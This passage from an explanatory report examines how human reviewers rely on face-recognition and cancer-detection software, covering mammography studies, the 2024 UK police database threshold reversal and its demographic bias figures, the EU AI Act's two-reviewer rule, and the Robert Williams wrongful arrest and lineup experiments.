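| Cancer, right place marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only wrong places marked | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the software recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. After six experienced readers re-examined the films, knowing where the cancers were, the researchers excluded six cancers as probably invisible. On the remaining unmarked cancers, readers were right 33% of the time with the software and 54% without it.

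An unmarked film seems to have made readers much more reluctant to recall a woman and to have had less effect on their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue. Readers with the software also recalled fewer of the women whose films were normal and unmarked, 6% compared with 12% for readers without it. Combining these rates with the 33% and 54% gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 with the software and 1.3 without it, and a criterion (c) of about 1.0 and 0.5. The calculation is rough because it pools all the readers.

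Alberdi and colleagues could not randomly assign readers, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The table gives some reason to worry that the two groups differed to begin with. Readers who saw the software's output did 9 points worse than readers who did not, even when the software had marked the right place. That difference is not statistically significant, but correct marks should have helped, so the group with the software may have been less inclined to recall anyone. That would not as easily explain its much larger disadvantage of 25 points on unmarked cancers. The group was also no less qualified on paper, since 12 of its 20 members were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 in the other group.

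The readers who saw the software's output had all used it in an earlier trial, where an unmarked film was less likely to show cancer. Each set of 60 cases in that trial had one or two unmarked cancers and six to eleven unmarked normal films. In the new set, about a third of the unmarked films showed cancer. Nobody told the readers that the software would do worse, and some did not notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting.

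Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways the lack of marks could have misled readers. Readers may have searched an unmarked film less thoroughly, which would be the kind of omission error Skitka found in her flight simulator. Or they may have noticed something odd and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, by Kunar and Watson, offers some support for the second explanation. In one of their experiments, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the software had marked the wrong place, though similar experiments did not always show this.

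### Different effects on different readers

In the earlier trial, each of the 50 readers judged the same 180 cases with and without the software, which avoids the problem of comparing different people. On average, the software made no significant difference. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the data to see whether opposite effects had cancelled out in this average.

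The researchers used readings done without the software to rate both the readers and the cancers. A reader's rating was the share of cancers they recalled minus the share of normal cases they recalled, and a cancer's difficulty was the number of readers who missed it. With the software, the 44 lower-rated readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, which is less than one extra cancer per reader. The six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers, or about two fewer per reader.

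The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the harder ones, so the best readers lost accuracy mostly where it gave them no help or marked the wrong place. This fits Alberdi and colleagues' results, but it does not isolate the effect of an unmarked film. When Povyakalo and colleagues analyzed the correctly marked cancers separately from the rest, neither group showed a significant effect.

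The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose how to group the readers and the cancers after seeing where the software appeared to help or harm. Some of the six readers may also have been lucky in the session without the software, which would make their results with it look worse by comparison. Povyakalo and colleagues think luck is unlikely to explain much, but six readers are too few to be sure.

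### Silence compared with "Cancer Absent"

When software finds nothing in an image, a designer can leave the image unmarked or have the software say that it found nothing. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, compared these two options in four experiments with a total of 152 people who were not medical experts. Each person looked at 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had added. The software flagged 20 of those 30, along with 90 normal images.

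| Experiment | Message on flagged images | Message on other images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People missed more cancers overall when every image carried a message than when only flagged images did. The gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was also wider, which suggests that "Cancer Absent" and "Cancer Not Likely" discouraged people from reporting a cancer more than no message did. False alarms did not differ between the two designs. People missed the fewest cancers when flagged images were labelled "Cancer Present" and the others had no label, and Patterson and Kunar recommend testing this version in clinics.

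Of the 190 images without a flag, 10 contained a cancer. Because no group worked without the software, the experiments can't show whether the lack of a flag made people miss more cancers than they would have missed on their own. In the second experiment, people missed more of the cancers marked "Cancer Likely" than of those with no message, and the researchers could not explain why.

### What carries over to a face search

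A radiologist with an unmarked film can still find the cancer by looking harder, because it is usually somewhere on the film. An investigator with an empty result has only the probe image and cannot look through a million photographs by eye. The investigator's equivalent mistake is to stop too soon, for example by not asking for a better image, not showing the probe to colleagues who might know the person, or ruling out a suspect who is in the gallery.

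An empty result is also less reassuring in a police face search than in breast screening. Very few women screened have cancer, so an unmarked mammogram is nearly always normal. The person police are looking for may well be in the gallery, and the images are often of much lower quality than mammograms.

The lesson about changing conditions probably carries over. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study had learned what an unmarked film meant from one set of cases, then met another set in which it meant something else. An officer who has mostly searched with clear photographs could make the same mistake with a blurred still, since an empty screen doesn't show that the miss rate has changed.

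In the face and fingerprint experiments described so far, people always had at least one candidate or pair to judge, so the experiments did not measure what people conclude from a search that returns no candidates. The closest condition was the "unresolved" label in Fysh and Bindemann's study, but people who saw it could still compare the two faces and decide for themselves.

### "No match", "no candidate above threshold" and "image unsuitable"

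Showing a message instead of an empty result would avoid the confusion officers experienced in Washington County, but "no match" sounds like a finding about the person. "No candidate above threshold" describes only what the software did, and makes it clearer that the right person could have scored too low. "Image unsuitable" is accurate when the software could not find a face or rejected the picture before comparing it. The search then provides no information about whether the person is in the gallery.

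The table shows what an agency loses by using "no match" for all of these. It assumes 1,000 searches, with half of the people in the gallery and no strangers reaching the threshold. The software misses 10% of enrolled people when the image is clear and 60% when it is poor.

| Search | Number | Empty results | Person is in the gallery | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 800 | 440 | 40 | 9% |
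| Poor image | 150 | 120 | 45 | 37.5% |
| Unsuitable image | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All searches | 1,000 | 610 | 110 | 18% |

An officer who sees only "no match" could learn from long experience that the person is in the gallery about 18% of the time. That figure is too high for clear images and much too low for poor ones. Even "no candidate above threshold" can appear for either kind of image, so the message would also need to include the image's quality or, better, the miss rate for similar images.

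Patterson and Kunar's results are a reason to avoid "no match", because their participants missed more cancers when the software explicitly reported no cancer. But Patterson and Kunar did not test a neutral message such as "no candidate above threshold", and their participants could still inspect the image themselves. They also cite Kunar and Watson's finding that people relied less on the software when told it was more fallible. Skitka's students, however, missed events that their automated aid failed to announce, even though they knew it could be wrong. A stated miss rate might therefore help, but an agency should not assume that officers will act on it.

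Agencies already attach warnings to positive results. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Privacy Policy* (2022) requires analysts to state with any identification that it is only an investigative lead. A similar warning on a blank result could read: "No candidate scored above the threshold. Searches with images of this quality miss about 60% of people who are in the database." Police forces, which already complain that blanks leave them without leads, might object that this message draws attention to the system's failures. It could also encourage officers to keep searching until a face appears, so it would need to suggest an alternative, such as finding a better image.

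An agency could test the wording with searches for volunteers, some of whom it had added to the database. It would show officers the empty results with different messages and ask them how likely each volunteer was to be in the database and what they would do next. If the images were like those in the table, good estimates of that likelihood would be about 9% for a clear image, 37.5% for a poor one and 50% for one the software had rejected.

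## Raising the match threshold: the UK police database and a 2026 experiment

For a few weeks in late 2024, face searches on the UK's Police National Database returned no matches far more often than before. Police leaders had raised the match threshold because the software falsely matched some groups of people much more often than others. They lowered it again after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

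The database holds about 19 million photographs that police took of people when they detained them. Forces run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the search algorithm, which Cognitec made.

### A threshold raised and lowered within weeks

The reversal became public in December 2025. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* described internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), whose threshold decisions applied to forces across the country. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%.

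Later official accounts confirm the increase, the reversal and the reason for it, but the dates are less clear. Wilding and Boffey write that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and that the NPCC then raised the threshold and reversed its decision the following month. The policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, looked into the episode in 2026. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* summarises the inspectorate's account, in which the NPCC told chief constables of the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month. Both accounts could be right if the NPCC decided on the increase in October.

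The policing minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament in a written answer, *Police* (2026), that the Home Office received the first test findings in March 2024 and that ministers learned of the bias that October. The government published the results in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard about the bias only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

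### False matches by sex and ethnicity

The test results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them police custody photographs. The gallery had roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteer was in the gallery in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914. The last five columns of the table give the share of searches for absent people that returned a stranger.

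| Threshold | Right person found | All | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 made false matches rarer for everyone and narrowed the gap in false match rates between Black and white women from 57 percentage points to 10, but the bias grew when measured as a ratio. At 0.70, a search for a Black woman who was not in the gallery was about five times as likely to return a stranger as the same search for a white woman. At 0.80, it was almost 100 times as likely. At 0.90, there were no false matches.

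The highest setting introduced a different inequality. Among volunteers who were in the gallery, it found 98% of those who were Asian, 91% of those who were white and 87% of those who were Black.

A false match harms the person in the gallery, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the probe. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also estimated who would be listed first if the people in the probes resembled those whom police arrest. Without a threshold, Black women made up 4% of the people listed first in searches for someone absent from the gallery. With a threshold of 0.70, their share rose to 9%, but only 13% of those searches returned anyone, so the number of Black women listed first fell from about four to about one per 100 searches.

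The figures for Black women come from only 60 volunteers. The test gallery was also balanced, unlike a police database. White men account for about 70% of arrests among the groups tested, so a white male suspect probably has many more potential lookalikes among the 19 million police photographs than he had in the test. The gap between groups could be narrower in practice than in the table.

### What the missing results contained

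The higher threshold cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces regarded the missing results as lost leads, and the NPCC documents record their complaint that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". But a search counts as producing a possible match even if it returns only the wrong people, so the two percentages don't measure how many offenders the higher threshold hid.

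Suppose police images were as good as the laboratory's and the higher threshold was 0.90. Of 1,000 searches, 140 would still return someone, and all of those results would be correct. Since the software finds 91.9% of enrolled people at that setting, about 152 of the people sought would be in the database. The lower threshold could then have found at most 12 more of them. Of the 420 results removed by the higher threshold, the other 408 or so would have contained only people other than the one sought.

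But many of the missing results might have included the offender, because police stills are often much worse than the volunteers' photographs. The NPCC could have checked by repeating searches from solved cases at both settings and counting how often the right person disappeared from the results, ideally using cases that police had solved without face search. Forces may not have had the records to do this. When HMICFRS inspected them in 2026, they generally "couldn’t clearly show performance improvements" from using face search at all, according to Biometric Update.

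The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's test, the software did so in 99.0% of searches at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85. If the Home Office's claim rests on that test, the present setting is probably about 0.80 or lower. The exact setting matters because when the person was not in the gallery, the software returned a stranger in 2.7% of searches at 0.80 and a third of searches at 0.70.

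### Officers as the safeguard

The government defends the lower threshold on the grounds that people review the results. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then checks any match the operator confirms. Police must treat the result as intelligence and look for other evidence before they act. The Home Office argues that these checks reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. Police reissued the guidance on these checks after the test results.

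Pete Fussey, who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that wrong matches waste police time. By November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned because of a false match.

The 2026 inspection gives reason to doubt that the checks always happen. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software, "which led to inappropriate investigative action". In a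 Home Office survey of 779 database users, about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a face match counts as legal evidence of identification, and nearly two-thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users responded, and people who remember their training may be more or less likely to do so.

Supervisors might not have noticed such problems. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records, but LBC reports that only 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales had audited enough. Another 22 sent in incomplete information or none. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, but because so few records exist, this is weak evidence that it had not.

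### The position in late 2026

Police still use the Cognitec algorithm. The Home Office and the NPCC told the data protection regulator that they are dealing with the bias through more training, reports to oversight bodies, equality assessments and plans to replace the algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that forces are still searching at settings they know to be biased.

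The replacement comes from another company, Idemia. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to be operating in 2026, but the government now plans to make it available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The government has also promised a law on police face recognition and a regulator that can pause deployments.

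The new algorithm might remove much of the reason for the dispute. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, it found every person in the gallery and returned no strangers, in any demographic group, across a wide range of thresholds. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* gives the range as 3052 to 3981 on the algorithm's own scale. With images of that quality, police would not have to give up leads to avoid false matches. With poor stills, they could face that choice again. Because the test produced no false matches, it also can't show how well officers would recognise one.

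### False matches that pass a strict threshold

Edakoth and colleagues measured how well people recognise false matches at different thresholds. They ran four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on good passport-style photographs of 2,087 people, and sorted the non-mated pairs (photographs of two different people) into three bands. Pairs in the loosest band would pass a threshold that lets through one non-mated pair in 1,000, but not one that lets through one in 10,000. The middle band ran from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the strictest from one in 100,000 to one in a million.

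For each algorithm, the researchers chose the three highest-scoring pairs in every band. The 801 untrained participants each judged one algorithm's pairs and a few mated ones, without seeing scores or verdicts. They wrongly accepted 21% of the pairs from the strictest band, compared with 8.5% from the loosest. Sensitivity fell from 1.81 in the loosest band to 1.24 in the strictest, mostly between the middle and strictest bands.

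The researchers also report that the criterion fell from 0.46 to 0.18, which they interpret as a weaker tendency to answer "different". The fall probably reflects how the criterion was calculated, rather than people becoming readier to say "same" when they saw the harder pairs. The pairs came in random order, and the researchers used the same mated pairs to calculate the criterion for every band. Because this fixes the hit rate, any rise in false alarms must lower both the sensitivity and the criterion, with the criterion falling half as much.

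The table shows how often people wrongly accepted the pairs from each algorithm. The percentages are estimates based on the researchers' published sensitivity and criterion values.

| Algorithm | Loosest band | Middle band | Strictest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |

Edakoth and colleagues conclude that before choosing an algorithm, an agency should consider how well reviewers catch its mistakes. Two products with the same published accuracy could leave reviewers with different kinds of false matches, perhaps because some algorithms rely on the same facial features that people do. But each figure in the table comes from only three pairs of faces, and one unusually close pair could account for much of the difference between two algorithms. About 200 people judged each set, so the results are precise for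 those pairs, but readers can learn little from them about the algorithm's other mistakes.

### Fewer errors, each harder to catch

A stricter threshold removes the weaker lookalikes, which people would mostly have rejected anyway, and leaves the strongest ones. Reviewers therefore see far fewer false matches, but wrongly accept a larger share of them.

Take a million comparisons between different people. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the software passes 1,000 of them to a reviewer, who wrongly accepts about 85 if the 8.5% rate applies to all. At one in 100,000, the software passes only 10, and at the 21% rate the reviewer accepts about two:

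0.001 × 0.085 = 0.000085

0.00001 × 0.21 = 0.0000021

The strict setting reduces the number of errors that get past both the software and the reviewer by a factor of about 40, even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of the false matches, 79% instead of 91.5%.

Both percentages come from the hardest pairs in each band, so people would probably do better on a typical pair from the same band. But police images are often poor, and officers know that the software has suggested a match, which can make people more likely to say "same". Specialist examiners would probably do better than these untrained participants.

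The strangers in a national database may also be harder to reject than any in the experiment. If the Cognitec software compares the probe with each photograph separately, the laboratory's results at a threshold of 0.70 imply a false match rate of about one in 450,000, which falls within the strictest band. At 0.80 the rate would be about one in 6.6 million. Edakoth and colleagues did not have enough photographs to test thresholds that strict, but they expect people to do even worse at them.

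In the UK dispute, the higher threshold would therefore have spared innocent people, even though officers would have caught a smaller share of the remaining errors. Reviewers would also have rejected some of the correct candidates that the lower threshold restored, which weakens the forces' complaint about lost leads. The participants recognised only 67% of the mated pairs, all of which had scored above the strictest threshold, and true matches with lower scores are probably even harder to recognise.

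### Two people to confirm a match

The European Union has written human review of this kind into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively and remain aware of automation bias.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, the article also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, so police face search may end up exempt in some countries. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, according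 to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A second reviewer helps more when the two people make different mistakes. If each wrongly accepts 21% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only about 4%. But people tend to find the same faces confusing. If half of the false matches are each accepted by 40% of reviewers and the other half by 2%, the average is still 21%, but two reviewers will both accept about 8%. Requiring both reviewers to agree also misses more true matches. If each recognises 67% of them, both could recognise as few as 45%.

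British police already have two people look at each match, an operator and the investigating officer, but the officer receives it only after the operator has confirmed it. If the officer knows that a trained colleague has confirmed the software's match, the officer's review is not the separate check that the EU's rule describes.

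## From a candidate list to one suspect: the Williams and Lynch cases

The Michigan State Police have a second person approve a face match before they send it to a detective. In March 2019 they searched for a man who had stolen watches from a shop in Detroit, and the software returned 486 candidates. The second person received only one of them, a driver's licence photograph of Robert Williams. Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020 for the theft, which he had not committed. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, this was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face match.

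Williams sued the city, and his lawyers questioned the people who had run the search. The testimony shows in unusual detail what each person saw between the candidate list and the arrest.

### Three searches with one photograph

A thief took five watches from a Shinola store in October 2018. The cameras filmed him from above and at a distance, and a baseball cap shaded his face. Five months later, Detroit police sent three stills to the state police. Jennifer Coulson, a state police examiner, chose one, cropped out other people and submitted it for a search. She described the search under oath in the ACLU's *Deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023).

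The software ran three searches at once. Two used different algorithms to search the state's driver's licence photographs and mugshots, and the third searched an FBI database. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) puts the gallery at about 49 million photographs. Michigan has about ten million residents, so many people must have been in it more than once.

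| Search | Photographs returned | Williams's position |
|---|---|---|
| Rank One algorithm, state database | 243 | Ninth |
| NEC algorithm, state database | 243 | Not on the list |
| FBI database | None | Not applicable |

When an algorithm in the state searches returned any photographs, it returned 243, however weak the last match was. Krystal Howard, Coulson's supervisor at the time, testified in the ACLU's *Deposition of Krystal Howard* (2023) that each photograph had a score out of 1,000 beneath it and that the state police had set no minimum score.

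Coulson knew that Williams was missing from the NEC list but did nothing about it. Like an empty result, his absence was evidence in his favour, but how strong depends on the algorithm. Howard called NEC's software "antiquated". The state police had used it since about 2001 without paying for updates, whereas Rank One's was new. If the old algorithm would have listed the right person in only 30% of searches with such a poor still, Williams's absence lowered the odds that he was the thief by only about 30%.

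The state police later replaced NEC's algorithm. Howard said the reasons were cost, better results in NIST's tests, and the fact that the new algorithm returned a list more often. Like the deputies in Washington County, she treated an empty result as a shortcoming of the software. Coulson did not know or ask why the FBI search had returned nothing.

The photograph in ninth place came from an expired licence. The state also had a newer photograph of Williams, but it did not come up as a likely match, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed on his behalf. Algorithms usually give true matches lower scores as the time between photographs increases. If Williams had been the thief, the newer photograph would probably have ranked at least as high, unless its angle or lighting was less like the still's. Argueta and colleagues cite research suggesting that when a top candidate's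 other photographs rank low, the person in the probe may not be in the gallery. Coulson did not check whether the licence was current and could not recall looking for other photographs of Williams, and no rule required her to do so.

### How the ninth face became the lead

Coulson compared the still with the candidates one at a time, feature by feature. She said the right person is usually among the first 25 when the probe image is clear, but she goes through as many as 150 when it is poor. She could not recall how many faces she had compared in this case, or whether she had continued after the ninth.

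She testified that she does not look at the scores, although they appear directly below the photographs, and she knew that the algorithm had put the most similar faces first. She passed over eight higher-ranked photographs, so she did not just accept the top result. Neither did Terry Green, who chose the print with the fourth-highest score in the Mayfield case. Rank may still have influenced how much time she gave each face, as it did for the fingerprint examiners in Dror and Wertheim's study.

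Williams's lawyer asked Coulson what similarities she had found, and she listed the placement of the features, the tips of the ears, the nose, the lips, the facial hair and the cheeks. These resemblances were probably real, but a search of 49 million photographs is likely to find strangers who share many features with the person in the probe image.

The examiners write a detailed comparison only for the face they choose, so nobody can look up how closely the eight photographs above Williams's resembled the thief, or why Coulson preferred his.

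She then emailed her report to Angela Yankowski, a more senior manager, who agreed with it. Yankowski received neither the candidate lists nor the detailed comparison. Howard said reviewers could open the original search and did so about half the time, but that nobody expected them to. A reviewer who has only the chosen pair can judge whether the two faces look alike, but needs the list to notice that another candidate looks more like the probe.

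### A report with one face

The report that reached Detroit showed the still and Williams's expired licence photograph. According to the complaint, it included no score and no other candidates. A notice in capital letters warned that the result was not a positive identification, that further investigation was needed, and that the result was not probable cause, the level of evidence American police need for an arrest. Nobody from the Detroit police contacted Coulson about the lead.

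The detective who took over the case in May 2019 put Williams's current licence photograph in a lineup with five others. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the store's employees did not take part in the lineup. The detective showed it to a loss-prevention contractor who had not been in the store that day and had only watched the footage. Another detective told the contractor that face recognition had already found a match. She brought a still from the footage, compared it with the six photographs and picked Williams.

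The detective wrote a request for an arrest warrant the same day. In it he said that face recognition had come back with "a hit" and that the contractor had identified Williams, but he did not mention that she had never seen the thief in person. A magistrate approved the warrant. Police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. When officers showed him the still, he held it up next to his face, and they realized he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks after the arrest.

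This account of the lineup and the warrant comes from Williams's side. The city settled in 2024 without admitting liability, so the account was never tested at trial. The table shows how much of the search result remained at each stage.

| Person | What they had | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Two lists of 243 faces, with ranks and scores | One face |
| Second reviewer | The report on that face | Her agreement |
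| Detective | The same report, with the warning | Williams's photograph among six |
| Contractor | Six photographs, a still and news of a match | A choice |
| Magistrate | A "hit" and an identification | An arrest warrant |

Williams's ninth place, his absence from the second list and the empty FBI result were left out at the first step. Each later person had less reason for doubt than the one before, although nobody had found any new evidence against Williams.

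### Why the warning did not help

Such warnings have long been standard on lead reports. In a letter about the Maryland State Police's policy, the ACLU of Maryland points out that officers had received a warning in most known cases of wrongful arrest after a face search. These cases can't show how often warnings work, because when an officer heeds one and drops a bad lead, no wrongful arrest follows.

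However, the Detroit report told officers to investigate further without stating how weak the lead was or what kind of investigation would test it. A detective could easily have thought that a lineup was enough. If the report had included Williams's rank, the number of candidates and the results of the other two searches, the detective would have had something specific to check.

Later policies did not help Williams either. In April 2019 Detroit's crime intelligence unit began requiring a second trained examiner to review each lead, but the department did not apply this rule to leads it already had. In September the department prohibited face searches in non-violent theft cases. Officers arrested Williams more than three months later on the basis of the old search.

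### Why a lineup repeats the search

A lineup works best when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his face, such as a fingerprint or a car. An innocent suspect should then look no more like the offender than the five fillers, the people shown with him who are known to be innocent. If the witness confidently picks the suspect, the police have new evidence.

A face search undermines this test because it selects the suspect for his resemblance to the offender. An innocent suspect may look more like the offender than any of the fillers do, and a witness who remembers the offender's face well may pick him for that reason. The witness's choice then partly repeats the software's result.

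The lineup in the Williams case was even weaker. The contractor knew the thief only from the footage, and she compared Williams with a still from it, much as Coulson and Yankowski had done. Three people had agreed that he resembled the man in the cap, but they had all relied on the same footage.

The detective used a different photograph of Williams, so the contractor did not judge the exact image that the software had found. This did not solve the problem, because the photograph still showed the face that the software had picked out.

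### Lineups built from larger galleries

Argueta and colleagues tested whether the problem gets worse as the gallery grows. They chose eight Black men from a collection of police booking photographs to serve as the offenders. For each man, they searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 photographs of other Black men and took the closest-matching stranger from each.

Each of 104 students learned the faces of six offenders. For each offender, the student studied one photograph of him and then sorted eight others by whether they showed him, until the sorting was correct. After a one-minute break, the student saw six lineup photographs, one at a time, and said whether each was the offender. Five were fillers, the same ones in every lineup for that offender. The other showed either the offender or one of the closest strangers.

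| Sixth photograph | Picked that person | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offender | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Closest stranger among 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Closest stranger among 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Closest stranger among 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Students picked the stranger from the largest gallery more than twice as often as either of the strangers from the smaller ones, and both differences are statistically significant. They also picked him about 2.4 times as often as the average filler, compared with 1.3 times for the other two.

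The evidence that wrong picks increase steadily with gallery size is weaker. Their share barely changed when the gallery grew tenfold, from 500 to 5,000, then doubled when the gallery grew about fivefold. The largest gallery came from a later release of the photograph collection, so size may not be the only difference. The researchers also used its lineups only in a second phase, after replacing two of the first six offenders. Filler picks rose too, although the rise was not statistically significant, so these lineups may have been harder for other reasons as well.

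The 20.2% represents 21 picks in 104 lineups, and those lineups contained only six different strangers, so one or two unusually close lookalikes could account for much of the increase. The paper's percentages also differ slightly between passages. For example, it gives accuracy with the offender present as both 53.9% and 54.9%, a difference of one lineup. The other discrepancies are just as small, and none of them affects the main result.

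Argueta and colleagues also claim in their abstract that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. Students who picked someone rated their confidence from 1 to 10, averaging 5.80, 5.44 and 6.18 for the small, middle and large galleries. Only the difference between the middle and large galleries is statistically significant. These averages include students who picked a filler, so they don't show how confident people were when they picked the lookalike. Students who picked someone from a lineup that included the real offender were more confident, averaging 7.46. A witness's confidence was therefore still somewhat informative, and police have reason to record it.

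The gallery in the Williams case was about 2,000 times as large as the largest one in the experiment, although it included people of every group and several photographs of many of them. The experiment always used the software's first choice, while Coulson chose the ninth. Argueta and colleagues doubt that involving a human examiner would change their conclusion, because the top candidates all tend to look more like the probe in a large gallery than in a small one. An examiner might even make things worse by choosing the candidate who looks most like the probe to a person, because the witness may see the same resemblance.

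Police could make the lineup fairer by choosing fillers who resemble the offender as closely as the suspect does. But earlier research that Argueta and colleagues cite found that when police draw fillers from a larger database, the fillers can look so much like the suspect that witnesses pick them by mistake. That protects an innocent suspect but makes a guilty one harder to identify.

### How much a witness's choice adds

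The experiment gives a rough idea of how much a lineup should change an investigator's mind. Students picked the real offender 54.9% of the time. When an innocent suspect came from the smallest gallery, they picked him 8.2% of the time, so they were 6.7 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. With the largest gallery, that ratio drops to 2.7.

The table applies these ratios to leads of different quality.

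| Chance that the lead is right before the lineup | After a pick, gallery of 500 | After a pick, gallery of 24,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 23% |
| 50% | 87% | 73% |
| 90% | 98% | 96% |

So a lineup after a face search provides some evidence, but it can't make a weak lead reliable. James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, once estimated that the technology used "by itself" would misidentify people 96% of the time. If only 4% of leads are right, a witness's choice with the larger gallery raises the chance that the lead is right to about 10%. Craig's estimate was informal, and the ratio comes from a handful of faces, but a magistrate who read only that a witness had picked the suspect would probably assume a much higher chance.

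With a gallery of many millions, the ratio could be lower still. If witnesses picked an innocent lookalike as often as the offender, the ratio would be 1, and the lineup would add no evidence against the suspect.

### The lead as a starting point

Police say that a face search only gives detectives a starting point. Coulson objected when Williams's lawyer said that the search had "identified" his client. She called her result a "viable candidate", someone the police agency should look into further, and agreed that it could be the wrong person. Craig blamed the arrest on the detective, whose work he called "clearly sloppy". A Maryland appeals court took a similar view of face searches in *Geiger v. State* (2017), holding that their reliability does not matter because the result is "simply a guide to put the investigator on the right track" and not evidence in court. Rouse quotes the ruling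 in a 2025 law review article, *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology*.

This is a reasonable position if the next step can prove the lead wrong. Police can follow up an anonymous tip even though it may be unreliable too. In the Williams case, several checks could have exposed the mistake. According to the complaint, the detective believed that the thief had also stolen from other shops, and police had a licence plate from those thefts that had no connection to Williams. Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the Shinola theft, so a few questions about his movements would have tested the lead better than another comparison of faces.

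The arrest of Porcha Woodruff, also in Detroit, shows how obvious the contrary evidence can be. After a face search in 2023, police put her photograph in a lineup, and a carjacking victim picked her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the victim had not described the carjacker as pregnant. Prosecutors pursued the case for a month before it was dismissed.

The court's argument in *Geiger* is harder to accept when the lineup depends on the search. Even if prosecutors never present the computer's result, they present the witness's choice, and the strength of that evidence depends on how police found the suspect.

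### Other evidence before the lineup

Indiana changed the order of these steps with a law that took effect in 2026. Its central rule, quoted by Argueta and colleagues, is that police who have used face recognition to identify a suspect "may not conduct a lineup unless there is other evidence" that the person committed the crime. The rule follows a wider recommendation by psychologists that police should have evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup.

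The table above shows why the order matters. If other evidence has already raised the chance that the lead is right to 90%, a mistake is unlikely after a pick, even with the larger gallery. But the quoted passage doesn't specify how strong the other evidence has to be. A car registered to the suspect and seen at the scene would make a large difference. A witness's description of a tall man with a beard would add much less, because it also describes the offender's appearance, and the software may already have selected for the beard.

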